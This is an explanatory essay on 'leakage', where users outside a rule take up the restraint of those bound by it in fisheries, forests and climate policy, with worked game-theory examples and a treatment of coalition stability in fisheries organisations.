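# Leakage from rules that bind only some users of a shared resource

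## What does it mean for a rule to leak?

Leakage is the change in what some people take from a shared resource, or in the harm they do, caused by other people agreeing to hold back. It can arise wherever a rule binds only some users. Suppose two fleets fish the same stock of cod and each lands 500 tonnes a year. One fleet accepts a quota and lands 400. The other, which has no quota, finds more cod in the water than before and lands 560. The total catch falls by only 40 tonnes, although the first fleet gave up 100. Economists and ecologists have studied versions of this problem in fisheries, forests, oil fields, groundwater and the climate. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where laws and voluntary pledges restrain only some developers.

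### Shared resources and partial regimes

*An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the commons* (1990), defines a common-pool resource, or shared resource for short, by two properties. Keeping people away from it is costly, though not impossible, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. A weather forecast has only the first property, since any number of people can use it without depleting it, while a loaf in a shop has only the second. Leakage of the kind in the cod example needs both. If one fleet's catch did not reduce what was available to others, the first fleet's restraint would leave no extra cod for the second to catch, and if exclusion were cheap, the first fleet would keep the second out.

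"Take" here includes using a resource to absorb waste. Ostrom's examples include the waste that a stream can absorb in a year, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) treats pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into the resource instead of taking something out.

Neither property settles who may use the resource or how much. Under open access anyone may use it and no rule limits use. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus of revenue over the cost of catching the fish. The mechanism is short. As long as fishing pays, another boat joins. Each skipper, as Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, restates the theory, weighs only his own costs and revenues and ignores what his catch does to everyone else's.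 Boats stop arriving only when the surplus has gone. Hardin told the story with cattle on a pasture open to all: the herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so he adds another, and so does everybody else. (Hardin got the fame, but Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that economists usually credit Gordon and his colleague Scott, whom Hardin does not mention.)

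Gordon's title called this condition "common property." Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected to the term in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (1975), arguing that property of any kind implies that somebody can exclude non-owners. Fish on the high seas belonged to nobody, not to a group. The owners of Europe's grazing commons set the dates of the season together and, where overgrazing threatened, gave each household a quota of animals, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Those commons lasted for centuries, some of them to the present. Hardin's pasture is open access, whereas a village pasture with quotas and a closed list of users is common property with rules.

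A partial regime has features of both. Its rules bind some users, the members, while others, the outsiders, can reach the same resource and face no limit from those rules. The cod quota is an example. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also describe a treaty on sockeye salmon from the Fraser River, which is not a partial regime, at least between its two parties, because it divides the catch equally between American and Canadian fishermen and binds both.

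Clear boundaries are the first of the eight design principles that Ostrom drew from her long-lived cases. Users must know where the resource ends and who has the right to draw on it. She argued that unless users close the resource to outsiders, people who contributed nothing may benefit from their efforts. At best the users' return shrinks, and at worst the outsiders destroy the resource. A partial regime doesn't meet this principle because, even if its membership is clear, outsiders can still use the resource.

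She also added that closing the boundary is not enough, because the people inside can still overuse the resource. A simple fishery model in *The Regulated Common Property*, published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, illustrates this. Each extra boat lowers every boat's catch by the same amount. If open access would draw in 100 boats, then by the model's formulas 50 boats would earn the largest joint profit. Two fishermen with exclusive access, each maximizing his own profit, would run about 67 boats in total. Ten would run about 91, so excluding outsiders achieves rather little when there are many members and no limits on them.

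The boundary principle gives good reason to worry about partial regimes, but it does not show that they fail. Ostrom chose her cases because they had endured, called her list of principles speculative, and declined to claim that they were necessary conditions. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, reports a result consistent with the principle from Robert Wade's study of 31 villages in South India, where rules of restraint were unlikely to last if the resource had unclear boundaries. But Wade's villages were not a representative sample, and Agrawal complains that the field relies on case studies and has too few systematic tests.

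### The leakage rate

Climate policy supplies the usual measure. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN panel that reviews climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. For any shared resource this becomes:

leakage rate = rise in outsiders' use caused by the rule ÷ members' cut

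net saving = members' cut × (1 − leakage rate)

In the cod example, the members cut 100 tonnes and the outsiders add 60. The leakage rate is 60%, so the net saving is 100 × 0.4 = 40 tonnes.

The leakage rate counts only changes caused by the rule. If the outsiders' catch rises by 80 tonnes, but 20 of those would have come anyway from a boat already on order, the rate is still 60%. The same applies to the members' cut. If a fleet would have landed 500 tonnes regardless, a quota of 500 tonnes is not a cut, and the rate has no meaning. Both figures compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes.

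At a rate of zero the outsiders do not react and the whole 100 tonnes stays in the sea. Anywhere between zero and 100% the rule still saves fish, though fewer than the members' logbooks suggest. At exactly 100% the members have borne a cost and the total catch has not moved. Above 100% the rule backfires: if the outsiders added 130 tonnes, the two fleets together would catch 30 tonnes more than if nobody had signed anything. And the rate can fall below zero, when outsiders cut back as well. Should they land 10 tonnes less because of the quota, the rate is −10% and the saving 110 tonnes. (The forest programme UN-REDD, in its glossary entry *Leakage*, calls this case "positive" leakage, meaning that it is welcome, so the word and the number have opposite signs.)

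Leakage rates above 100% have been discussed mainly as a concern about models. The IPCC traces the higher estimates for carbon to assumptions such as increasing returns to scale and identical products from every country, and it cites other studies that describe such outcomes as unlikely. One reason is that the energy-intensive industries that trade internationally, and so could plausibly move, account for only 15–20% of industrialised countries' CO2 emissions. That reason is specific to carbon, since a fishing fleet is mobile almost by definition and how far it goes depends on what another tonne of fish is worth to it.

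### What leakage is not

Cheating by members also reduces the saving, but it differs from leakage because cheats break a rule that binds them. The outsider that lands 560 tonnes has no quota to break, unlike a member that lands 420 against a quota of 400. A regime can deter cheating with monitors and fines, but fines don't work on a fleet over which the monitors have no authority. In an example that the FAO text takes from Ostrom, a user gains one unit by breaking the rule and the fine is two units, which is enough if the monitors never err. If they catch only 70% of violators and wrongly punish 30% of those who comply, the fine has to exceed 1 ÷ (0.7 − 0.3), or 2.5 units, before complying is the better choice.

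Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden, and it need not change anyone's behaviour. If the outside fleet lands its usual 500 tonnes but burns less fuel because cod are more plentiful, it is free riding, and the leakage rate is zero. But if the fleet spends its usual hours at sea and catches more, the increase is leakage, even though no skipper decided to fish more. Free riding can do damage even without leakage. SESMAD, a database in which researchers code cases of environmental governance, includes a note on the danger that people who manage a resource well lose their motivation when they feel that others are living off their efforts.

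Members may also shift their own activity to where the rule does not apply. In a Californian case in SESMAD, groundfish quotas fell and fishermen reportedly turned to Alaskan stocks and to salmon, albacore and crab. The evidence is anecdotal, and whether the new targets suffered is unknown. Many other entries read "no leakage", but for some the only comment is "no evidence", which may mean that nobody looked. SESMAD classifies the Californian case as leakage, as many conservationists would. But the fishermen are members, and a wider rule could cover their new activity, so it is cleaner to subtract what they shift from the members' cut. Suppose the cod quota covers only inshore water, and the members catch 30 tonnes more of the same stock offshore. Their real cut is then 70 tonnes, so the outsiders' extra 60 tonnes makes the leakage rate 86% and leaves a saving of 10 tonnes.

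Whether moving an activity counts as leakage depends on who the member is. In climate policy the members are usually countries, so a steel firm that builds its next furnace in a non-member country adds to an outsider's emissions, which counts as leakage. If the firm itself had signed the pledge, the same furnace would not count, because a member would have moved its own activity.

Leaving the rule is also different from leakage. If a quarter of the quota fleet quits and returns to its old catch, the members' cut drops from 100 tonnes to 75 because those boats have stopped holding back, whereas leakage is a response to restraint that continues. Leakage can cause members to leave, though. Hardin's later entry for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes how people who do not hold back gain at the expense of the "angels" who do, until some of the angels see that they are losing out,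 give up and grab their share. Ostrom similarly argued that when others can destroy a resource whatever the local users do, even people who have limited their harvest for years begin to discount the future heavily.

### Tonnes and harm

The IPCC itself calls the leakage rate a simple indicator that does not cover the full range of effects. One thing it can miss is damage. For carbon dioxide this hardly matters, because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. For most other resources the place and the method make a difference. If the outside fleet drags gear that does twice as much damage per tonne as the members' gear, its extra 60 tonnes do the harm of 120 member tonnes. The rate counted in fish is still 60%; counted in harm it is 120%, and the quota has made matters worse while saving 40 tonnes of cod. In general:

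leakage rate in harm = leakage rate in quantity × (outsiders' harm per unit ÷ members' harm per unit)

If the leakage rate measured in quantity is 60%, the rule stops reducing total harm once outsiders do about 1.7 times as much damage per unit as members do. If outsiders do half as much damage per unit as members, the leakage rate measured in harm is only 30%.

Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025) warn in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* that protecting land in one place can push farming or logging into places that are richer in species, or that yield less per hectare and so need more land for the same output. The damage there may then exceed the local gain. Wild Magazine's *The Hidden Cost of Conservation* attributes to this research the estimate that restoring 1,000 square kilometres of British farmland could do up to five times as much ecological damage overseas as it does good at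 home. This figure is a second-hand upper bound, and it depends on where the replacement food would be grown.

A total, in tonnes or in harm, also doesn't show who bears the leakage. Andrews, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive responses to inter-group competition over natural resources*, observe that much research has measured leakage but little has examined how it affects the communities it reaches. In their models, those communities can defend themselves, but they often lose something by doing so, and their defences sometimes cause further leakage to others.

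### How members' restraint reaches outsiders

Four routes lead from the members' cut to a change in what outsiders do.

- The freed resource: what members leave behind is easier or more rewarding for others to take, and Bruckner, Edenhofer and colleagues make a similar point about emissions, where a country's most favourable answer to other countries' cuts is to emit more.
- Prices: a smaller catch by members raises the price of fish and makes another trip worthwhile for outsiders, while with fossil fuels the effect runs through demand, since members burn less, the world price falls and outsiders burn more.
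- Relocation: production moves to places where the rule does not apply, as when energy-intensive industry shifts to countries with weaker climate policy.
- Imitation: outsiders copy the members' methods or standards, which lowers their use or their harm and can push the rate below zero.

Several of these effects can occur at once and work in opposite directions. A carbon tax might drive some steelmaking abroad but also lead to a cleaner furnace that foreign mills later buy. A study that measures only the lost steel orders would then overestimate the leakage rate.

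## How much of the members' restraint do outsiders take up?

When members leave more of a resource behind, the share that outsiders take up depends heavily on how many outsiders there are. A very simple game gives an exact figure. Each user i chooses an amount of use, x_i, which could be boats or days at sea. Total use is X, every unit of use earns A − X, and so user i earns

x_i × (A − X)

Under open access, total use ends up at A, the level at which nobody earns anything. This is the FAO fishery model from the previous section with different letters.

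### One outsider takes half

Suppose that the members together use M and that there are m outsiders. For an outsider that already uses x, one more unit brings in A − X but lowers the return on each of its x units by one. It therefore expands until the gain equals the loss:

x = A − X

Every outsider does the same, so total use is M + mx. Substituting this for X gives

x = (A − M) ÷ (m + 1)

outsiders' total use = m × (A − M) ÷ (m + 1)

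If the members cut their total use, M, by one unit, the m outsiders together increase theirs by m/(m + 1) of a unit. This fraction is the leakage rate. One outsider takes up half of any cut, two take up two thirds, five take up 83% and twenty take up 95%. Each outsider takes 1/(m + 1) of the cut, and the same amount stays in the resource.

The leakage rate depends on how many outsiders decide separately, not on their size or on how much the members cut. Five outside fleets under one management would take back half of the members' cut instead of 83%, because a single manager would bear all the damage the fleets do to one another. As long as the number of outsiders is fixed, the rate stays below 100%, so every cut leaves the resource at least slightly better off.

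With free entry, the leakage rate is 100%. At the outsiders' best choice each one earns (A − X)², so if a newcomer has to spend F to start, newcomers keep arriving until (A − X)² falls to F. Total use X is then A − √F whatever the members do, so new users take up any room the members make.

If there are ten users and A = 110, each uses 10 without rules. Total use is then 100, each unit returns 10, and each user earns 100. Their combined earnings would be highest at a total use of 55, where each would earn 302.5, about three times as much.

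If five of them sign an agreement and halve their combined use from 50 to 25, the other five increase theirs from 50 to 70.8. Total use falls by only 4.2 units, to 95.8, so the leakage rate is 83%. Each member's earnings fall from 100 to 71, while each outsider's rise to 201. Combined earnings for all ten rise from 1,000 to about 1,358, but the outsiders gain more than the entire increase. Members who value the resource for its own sake might still accept losing 146 in joint earnings to reduce total use by 4.2 units, which costs them 35 per unit.

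If eight users halve their use instead, the two outsiders' combined use rises from 20 to 46.7. Leakage is 67%, and total use falls to 86.7. Each member earns 117, so the same cut is now profitable.

New entrants would undermine either agreement. If starting up costs 100, exactly what each user earned before there were any rules, the five members' cut of 25 makes room for two or three newcomers using 10 each, while the existing outsiders keep their use the same. Total use returns to about 100, and each member earns about 50 because it uses half as much as before at the old return per unit.

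### How many have to join

Coverage matters so much to the members' earnings because each additional member cuts its own use and also stops being an outsider that takes up the other members' restraint. A member that halves its use earns more than before only if the return per unit more than doubles, from 10 to above 20. The return reaches 14.2 with five members, 18.75 with seven, and 23.3 with eight.

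Halving was an arbitrary choice, though. How far a group would cut if it cared only about its earnings depends on who moves first.

If members and outsiders choose at the same time, the group takes the outsiders' use as given. Five members facing outsiders who use 50 would do best to use 30 between them, which would raise their joint earnings from 500 to 900 if the outsiders stayed at 50. But the outsiders expand, the group cuts further in response, and the adjustment ends with the outsiders using 78.6 in total and the group using 15.7, no more than a single outsider uses. The members' joint earnings are then 247, or 49 each, about half of what they earned with no agreement.

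Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, found this in a study of companies. If identical firms have constant unit costs and the price falls in a straight line as output rises, their profits follow the same formula as the game above. A merged firm cuts output to raise the price, and its rivals respond by producing more. The merging firms would gain if their rivals' output stayed the same, but the rivals' expansion causes a loss that exceeds this gain unless at least 80% of the firms take part.

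The 80% threshold is the minimum, and it applies to an industry of five firms. For ten firms the threshold is about 81.5%, so nine have to join. In the resource game, eight members would earn 94.5 each, slightly less than with no rules, and nine would earn 149 each. The formula that Salant and colleagues give implies that, with n users, there can be at most √(n + 1.25) − 1.5 outsiders before the group earns less than it would with no rules. That allows one outsider among ten users but only eight among a hundred.

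The group does better if it can fix its use first and let the outsiders respond, because it then takes the leakage into account from the start. Its joint earnings are M × (A − M) ÷ (m + 1), which are highest at M = A/2, here 55, however many outsiders there are. Five members already use 50, so they earn most by expanding to 55, not by cutting. The outsiders then reduce their use from 50 to 45.8, and total use rises slightly. Salant and colleagues make the corresponding point about mergers: a merged firm that anticipates its rivals' response never loses by merging. But where a merged firm that didn't anticipate the response would lose, one that did would almost inevitably produce more than it.

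Six members start with a combined use of 60, above the 55 that is best for them, so they cut back. This raises their payoff by less than 1%, and total use falls from 100 to 99. In general, a group that can commit to a level of use has a reason to hold back only if it contains more than (n + 1)/2 of the n users.

| Members out of ten | Leakage rate | Each member earns if members halve their use | Each member earns if all choose at once | Each member earns if members commit first |
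|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 71 | 49 | 101 (by expanding) |
| 6 | 80% | 80 | 56 | 101 |
| 7 | 75% | 94 | 69 | 108 |
| 8 | 67% | 117 | 95 | 126 |
| 9 | 50% | 163 | 149 | 168 |
| 10 | no outsiders | 300 | 303 | 303 |

(Without rules each user earns 100.)

A group whose quota is set by law before the season, where outsiders can read it, is close to moving first. A group that revises its limit every year after seeing what outsiders caught is closer to choosing at the same time as them. In either case, a group of five has no financial reason to restrain itself. Its restraint might still help the resource, but the members would have to value that for its own sake or be paid for it. Whenever members cut their use, an outsider earns more than a member (544 against 117 when eight halve their use), which gives every member a reason to leave.

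### Enclosing one patch

Costello, Quérou and Tomini (2013), in *Partial enclosure of the commons*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. In their model, giving a single owner exclusive rights to one part of a resource while the rest stays under open access never lowers the stock anywhere, nor anyone's profit outside the enclosed part.

The model divides the resource into patches, each of which starts a period with some stock of fish. Users harvest part of the stock, the rest grows, and the fish then disperse, with a fixed fraction going to each patch. The price of fish is constant, but the cost of catching one more rises, or at least doesn't fall, as fish in the patch become scarcer. In an open patch, users keep fishing until the next fish costs as much to catch as it sells for.

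The owner of an enclosed patch stops earlier, leaving a remainder e that satisfies

p − c(e) = δ × D × [p − c(x′)] × g′(e)

The left side is the profit from catching one more fish today, the price p less the cost c at that level of scarcity. The right side is what the owner gets by leaving it. The fish adds g′(e) fish to next period's population, a fraction D of them stays in the patch, each is worth the price less the cost of catching it at next period's stock x′, and δ discounts the result because it comes later. The right side excludes fish that swim out, since the owner expects to lose them, but someone who owned every patch would count those too.

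As long as the right-hand side is positive, the owner leaves more fish than open access would. Some of their offspring drift into the open patches, which then start the next season with more fish. Boats there catch all of the extra fish and leave the same number as before, because the number they leave depends only on price and cost. The users of the open patches are also better off, since the first fish of the season are the cheapest to catch.

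Leakage here is substantial, because outsiders take all the fish that spill over, though they can't take those that stay in the owner's area. In the ten-user game, no fish are out of outsiders' reach because everyone draws on a single pool. Setting D to zero in the owner's condition has the same effect. The right-hand side becomes zero, so the owner fishes as hard as everyone else and the enclosure achieves nothing.

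Enclosing a patch can bring only a small gain even when D is well above zero. Costello and colleagues illustrate the model with 13 patches around the northern Channel Islands off California, using growth and dispersal figures loosely based on data. Under open access, every patch ends the season with 15 units of fish, which is 8% to 15% of what it could support. A single owner would leave 18.7 to 47.1 units, depending on the patch. Enclosing the least suitable patch raises the total stock by 2% and total profit by 0.2%. Enclosing the best patch for stock raises the total stock by 16%, while total profit rises by at most 5%, when a different patch is enclosed. Good patches to enclose combine fast growth with a high D.

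If catching a fish costs the same however scarce fish are, the condition simplifies to 1 = δ × D × g′(e), which is harder to meet. With the example's average growth rate of 0.49 and its δ of 0.9, an owner would leave no fish unless at least about 75% of them stayed in the patch. When all the example's patches are alike, 20% stay, so enclosure would neither help nor harm.

### What the patch model assumes

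The reassuring result holds only if the open patches are already so depleted that fishing them harder would not be profitable. Enclosing a neighbouring patch then gives boats no reason to fish the open ones more. Many resources outside a rule are not that depleted. A remote fishing ground or a forest without a road may have few users so far, and a restriction elsewhere can drive more users to it.

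The users whom the new owner shuts out are part of the same problem, but Costello and colleagues do not model where they go. They mention in a footnote that former users who get no compensation would lose, which qualifies the claim that nobody is worse off. In the model, those users hardly affect the fish stock if they move to an open patch, because it is already fished to the break-even point. Where open patches are not yet fished that heavily, displaced boats add to the pressure. Costello, Querou and Tomini (2015) make more cautious claims in the journal version, published two years later. They say that partial enclosure "typically improves welfare" and that all users "can be made better off", where the draft had "always" for "typically" and "are" for "can be".

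The fixed price matters too. In the Channel Islands example the cost of catching a fish is 15 divided by the stock, so at a price of 1 boats stop when 15 units are left. If the owner's restraint pushed the price up to 1.2, they would go on to 12.5. All twelve open patches would then end the season with 17% fewer fish, which could easily outweigh what the owner saves in one. (Later the price may come down again, if the larger stock in the enclosed patch eventually supports larger catches.)

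Fischer and Laxminarayan (2010), in *Managing partially protected resources under uncertainty*, study that price route on its own. In their model, two pools supply the same product, and the resource doesn't move between them. In the main case buyers want a fixed total amount, so whatever one pool stops supplying must come from the other. Costs rise as a pool gets more crowded. Users of an open pool expand until the price equals their average cost, whereas a private owner stops earlier, where the price equals the cost of the last unit.

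Suppose two identical pools face a total demand of 120. If both are open, each supplies 60. If an owner encloses one and behaves as a price-taker, then by the model's formulas the enclosed pool supplies 40 and the open one 80. Leakage is 100% because demand is fixed. The total cost of production rises by 11%, because the open pool is overcrowded and the enclosed one is underused. An owner with monopoly power would cut the enclosed pool's supply to 30, and the total cost would rise by 25% instead. Fischer and Laxminarayan conclude that in many cases partial enclosure costs more than leaving everything open, unless it covers a large enough share of the resource.

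The example of identical pools is unfavourable to enclosure, because the even split under open access already had the lowest possible cost. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that. Fischer and Laxminarayan credit the economists de Meza and Gould with several other examples. A burglar alarm protects one house but may send the burglar next door, so a street can be better off with alarms in every house, or in none, than in only some. A toll relieves congestion on a motorway by moving traffic onto side roads, which then become congested. Fischer and Laxminarayan add the example of antibiotics. A patent gives its holder a reason to preserve a new drug's effectiveness, but if the holder charges a high price, more patients get older drugs whose effectiveness nobody owns, and bacteria become resistant to those.

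The two models disagree less than they seem to. In Fischer and Laxminarayan's model, the spillover disappears if buyers can get a perfect substitute at a constant price, because the substitute replaces whatever the owner holds back. Costello and colleagues assume a constant price. Enclosure therefore looks safest where the product sells into a large world market whose price barely changes when one owner holds back, and where most of the resource stays within the enclosed area. It looks worst where the enclosed area supplies much of a market with few alternatives.

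### What moves the rate

Two additions make the ten-user game more realistic. Let each extra unit cost an outsider c more than the one before, and let only a share s of the members' use affect the outsiders' return, because fish or water move slowly between them. The leakage rate becomes

s × m ÷ (m + 1 + c)

With five outsiders, c = 0 and s = 1, the rate is 83%, as before. It falls to 50% if only c changes, to 4, and to 25% if only s changes, to 0.3. With both changes it is 15%. Salant and colleagues likewise note that rising costs may weaken rivals' response to a merger.

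A hard limit on capacity works even better for the members. Suppose that five users halve their use and the five outsiders don't have the boats or licences to go above 12 units each. The outsiders would like to use 14.2 each but stop at 12, or 60 in total. Leakage drops to 40%, and each member earns 125, more than without any rules. A group of five could not gain from restraint when outsiders could expand freely. The limit may not last, since higher returns give outsiders a reason to buy more boats.

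Imitation aside, leakage is negative only if outsiders' own use becomes less rewarding when members hold back, which makes s negative. That might happen if outside boats find fish by following the members' fleet. When the fleet stays in port, the outside boats catch less and make fewer trips.

The rate can also exceed 100%, for example when outsiders' costs fall as they grow. If a single outsider's costs drop by 1.2 with each extra unit, c is −1.2 and the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.8, or 125%. Economies of scale that strong are unlikely to last over a wide range.

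The ten-user game also lasts only one season, while a real stock regrows and both sides adjust to it year after year. Benchekroun (2003), in *Unilateral production restrictions in a dynamic duopoly*, analysed two firms that exploit the same renewable resource and found that restricting one of them may leave a smaller stock in the long run. Other restrictions in the same model raise both the stock and the restricted firm's long-run profit. So in theory a restriction can backfire, depending on how it is set. Regrowth can also relax the coverage condition. A working paper co-written by Benchekroun, on mergers among users of a renewable resource, reports a range of stock levels at which any merger is profitable, including mergers that lose money in the one-season game.

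It is easier for leakage to exceed 100% when it is measured in harm rather than in amount used. This happens with five outsiders if their use is more than 1.2 times as harmful per unit as the members' use, and with twenty if it is more than 1.05 times as harmful.

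## Will users join a partial regime and keep to it?

In the calculations so far, the membership of a partial regime was fixed. In practice users decide whether to join, and an agreement that would be worthwhile with nine or ten members is of little use if the ninth and tenth would rather stay out.

### When a coalition is stable

Economists often test whether an agreement is stable using a definition from d'Aspremont and colleagues' 1983 study of price cartels. A coalition is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). When deciding whether to join or leave, each user assumes that nobody else will join or leave, but that everyone will adjust how much they use.

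In the ten-user game, suppose that members share their earnings equally and that members and outsiders choose their use at the same time. When all ten are members, each earns 302.5. If one leaves, the other nine act as a single user facing one rival. Each side then uses 36.7 and earns 1,344, which the nine members split for 149 each. A second member would raise its earnings from 149 to 756 by leaving too, and a third would raise its earnings from 95 to 484.

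| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 302.5 | no outsiders | 1,344 |
| 9 | 149 | 1,344 | 756 |
| 8 | 95 | 756 | 484 |
| 7 | 69 | 484 | 336 |
| 6 | 56 | 336 | 247 |
| 5 | 49 | 247 | 189 |
| 4 | 47 | 189 | 149 |
| 3 | 50 | 149 | 121 |
| 2 | 61 | 121 | 100 |

Leaving pays at every size, so the coalition unravels until all ten users are back at 100.

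Outsiders do better with every user that joins, because a joiner stops competing with the group and the return on each unit rises. When the ninth user joins, the payoff to the one still outside rises from 756 to 1,344, while the joiner's falls from 756 to 149. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, consider this benefit to outsiders the main reason large coalitions are hard to form when nobody can be kept out of the resource.

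Dividing the earnings differently would not keep the coalition of ten together. Each member would have to receive at least the 1,344 available outside, or 13,444 in total, and the coalition earns only 3,025.

If only two users share the resource, an agreement between them can hold. Each earns 1,512.5 with the agreement and 1,344 without it, and if either leaves, the agreement ends because there is nobody else to restrain. With three users, a full agreement gives each user 1,008, but one who left would get 1,344 because the other two would go on cooperating. An agreement between just two of the three also fails, since its members earn 672 each and either could get 756 by quitting.

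A coalition that can fix its use before outsiders choose does a little better. With six members out of ten users, each member earns 101, and a member that left would earn 84. An outsider earns 121 and would earn 108 if it joined. A coalition of six is therefore stable, but only because its members give up almost nothing, and total use falls by only 1%.

The analysis so far covers a single season. Users who meet every year can also threaten one another. Suppose all ten agree to take 5.5 units each and to go back to 10 permanently if anyone takes more. A cheat does best by taking about 30 units, which earns 915 that season but only 100 a season afterwards, instead of 302.5. Cheating is unprofitable as long as users value next season's earnings at roughly 75% or more of this season's. But a leaver may bet that the others won't carry out the threat, because the remaining nine could still earn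 149 each by continuing to cooperate, compared with 100 if they went back to 10 units.

### Agreements without an enforcer

Countries that share a fish stock or an atmosphere have no government above them to hold them to a treaty, so any agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country finds it in its own interest to join and to stay. Finus, Schneider and Pintassilgo, in *The Incentive Structure of Impure Public Good Provision*, trace the theory of such environmental agreements to Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994).

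McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, use a version simple enough to work through by hand. Each of n players either contributes one unit to a public good or contributes nothing. A unit costs the contributor c and brings every player, the contributor included, a benefit b. Contributing alone never pays, because b is less than c, but everyone gains if all contribute, because n × b is more than c. A coalition of s contributors leaves its members no worse off than no cooperation at all if

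s × b ≥ c

The smallest coalition that satisfies this condition is the only stable one.

In an example with ten players, contributing has a cost of 10 to the contributor and a benefit of 3 to every player. Four contributors give everyone 12, so each contributor earns 2 after subtracting the cost. If one left, the other three would lose by contributing (9 − 10), so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 2. Each member knows this, so the coalition of four survives. A fifth player has no reason to join, because it would earn 5 as a member and already gets 12 as an outsider. With five or more members, anyone can gain 7 by leaving, because the rest will still contribute.

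There is no leakage in this game because outsiders contribute nothing whether or not a coalition exists. Free riding alone keeps the coalition small. In the ten-user game, outsiders free ride and also expand their use, which helps explain why no coalition is stable there when everyone chooses at once.

Changing the benefit while the cost stays at 10 gives an awkward pattern.

| Benefit to each player from one unit | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain if all ten contribute | Total gain with the stable coalition | Share of the possible gain |
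|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 1.3 | 8 | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Eight of the ten players join where there is least to gain, and only two join where there is most. Barrett first described this for global emissions, and Pintassilgo and colleagues call it the paradox of the global commons, meaning that cooperation achieves little where it would be most useful. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much, since the members may only have had little to gain from cheating one another.

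The small model assumes that players either contribute or don't, that they are all alike, and that nobody can pay anybody else. Relaxing the last two assumptions makes a real difference, at least when there are few users.

### Fisheries organisations

Many fish stocks cross from the waters of coastal states into the high seas, where any country may fish. These stocks supply about a fifth of the world's marine catch. Under a 1995 UN agreement, regional fisheries management organisations are supposed to manage them, with the interested states setting limits together. Under the agreement, only members and states that follow an organisation's rules may fish the stocks it manages. But membership is voluntary, and non-members have often fished anyway, so each organisation is in effect a partial regime.

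Pintassilgo and colleagues modelled states' decisions to join a fisheries regime. In their model, the fish population grows fastest at half the maximum the sea can support and stops growing at the maximum. A state's catch depends on its fishing effort, measured as the time its boats spend at sea, and on the number of fish. Each unit of effort costs the same amount. States first decide whether to join. Then the members choose the effort that maximizes their joint profit, while each outsider maximizes its own. The results describe the long run, when the stock has settled at a level where growth replaces the catch.

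If all the states have the same costs, this is the ten-user game with some biology added. Ten states acting separately lose 67% of the profit they could make together, just as the ten users do (they make 1,000 instead of 3,025). An agreement is stable only if there are just two states.

Real fleets have different costs, so Pintassilgo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations in which they drew each state's costs at random. They also allowed members to pay one another. They counted a coalition as internally stable if its joint profit could give every member at least what it would earn by leaving. If the profit is too small for that, at least one member would earn more by leaving, however the coalition shares the profit.

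| Number of states | Profit lost if all act separately | Chance that an agreement of all states is stable | Share of the possible gain that stable coalitions achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 77.7% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 39.9% | 10.3% | 30.4% |
| 7 | 49.4% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 58.8% | about 0% | 2.8% |

The outlook for cooperation is good with two or three states. When there are ten, they lose more than half of the possible profit, and stable coalitions recover almost none of the loss. Pintassilgo and colleagues cite a survey of real fisheries organisations by Bjørndal and Martin (2007), who also concluded that cooperation becomes harder as the number of actual and potential users grows.

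Cost differences help stable coalitions form, which surprised the modellers. Among five states with identical costs, no coalition is stable and the gain is zero. Stable coalitions achieve 9.9% of the possible gain if costs vary moderately around the same average, and 23.3% if they vary twice as widely. This is because members can leave the fishing to whichever of them does it most cheaply and split the savings. Larger cost differences leave more to split, which makes it easier to match what each member could earn outside the coalition.

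That result depends on generous assumptions about payments between members. In the model, the member with the lowest costs does all the fishing and pays the others not to fish. A government might find that hard to justify to its fishing communities. With ten states, even the wide spread of costs raises the achieved gain to only 2.8%.

Better fishing technology makes agreement harder because it lowers the cost of fishing. When fishing is cheap relative to the price of fish, outsiders expand more readily and members gain more by leaving. With five states, stable coalitions achieve 17.6% of the possible gain when average costs are high but only 8.5% when they are low. Pintassilgo and colleagues suggest that rapid technical progress in fishing these stocks may partly explain why organisations have struggled to hold together.

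A new fleet that starts fishing outside the organisation makes everyone else poorer and lowers the stock. In the journal version, *Stability and success of regional fisheries management organizations*, Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2010) report that new entrants also give members more reason to leave and non-members less reason to join. The simplest example is the step from two users to three in the ten-user game's formulas, where the third user's arrival undoes a stable agreement between the first two.

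### The new-member problem

A newcomer can also weaken an agreement by joining it. In the ten-user game, each user that joined was already using the resource, so the others gained when it cut back. A state that has never fished the stock has nothing to cut back, and it brings in more boats and expects part of the quota.

The 1995 agreement opens fisheries organisations to every state with a real interest in the stock, and the members can't turn away a state that accepts the rules. The agreement doesn't settle how large a share a new member should receive, or whether it has to pay for one. Members that rebuild a stock may therefore have to share the catch with states that join once it has recovered.

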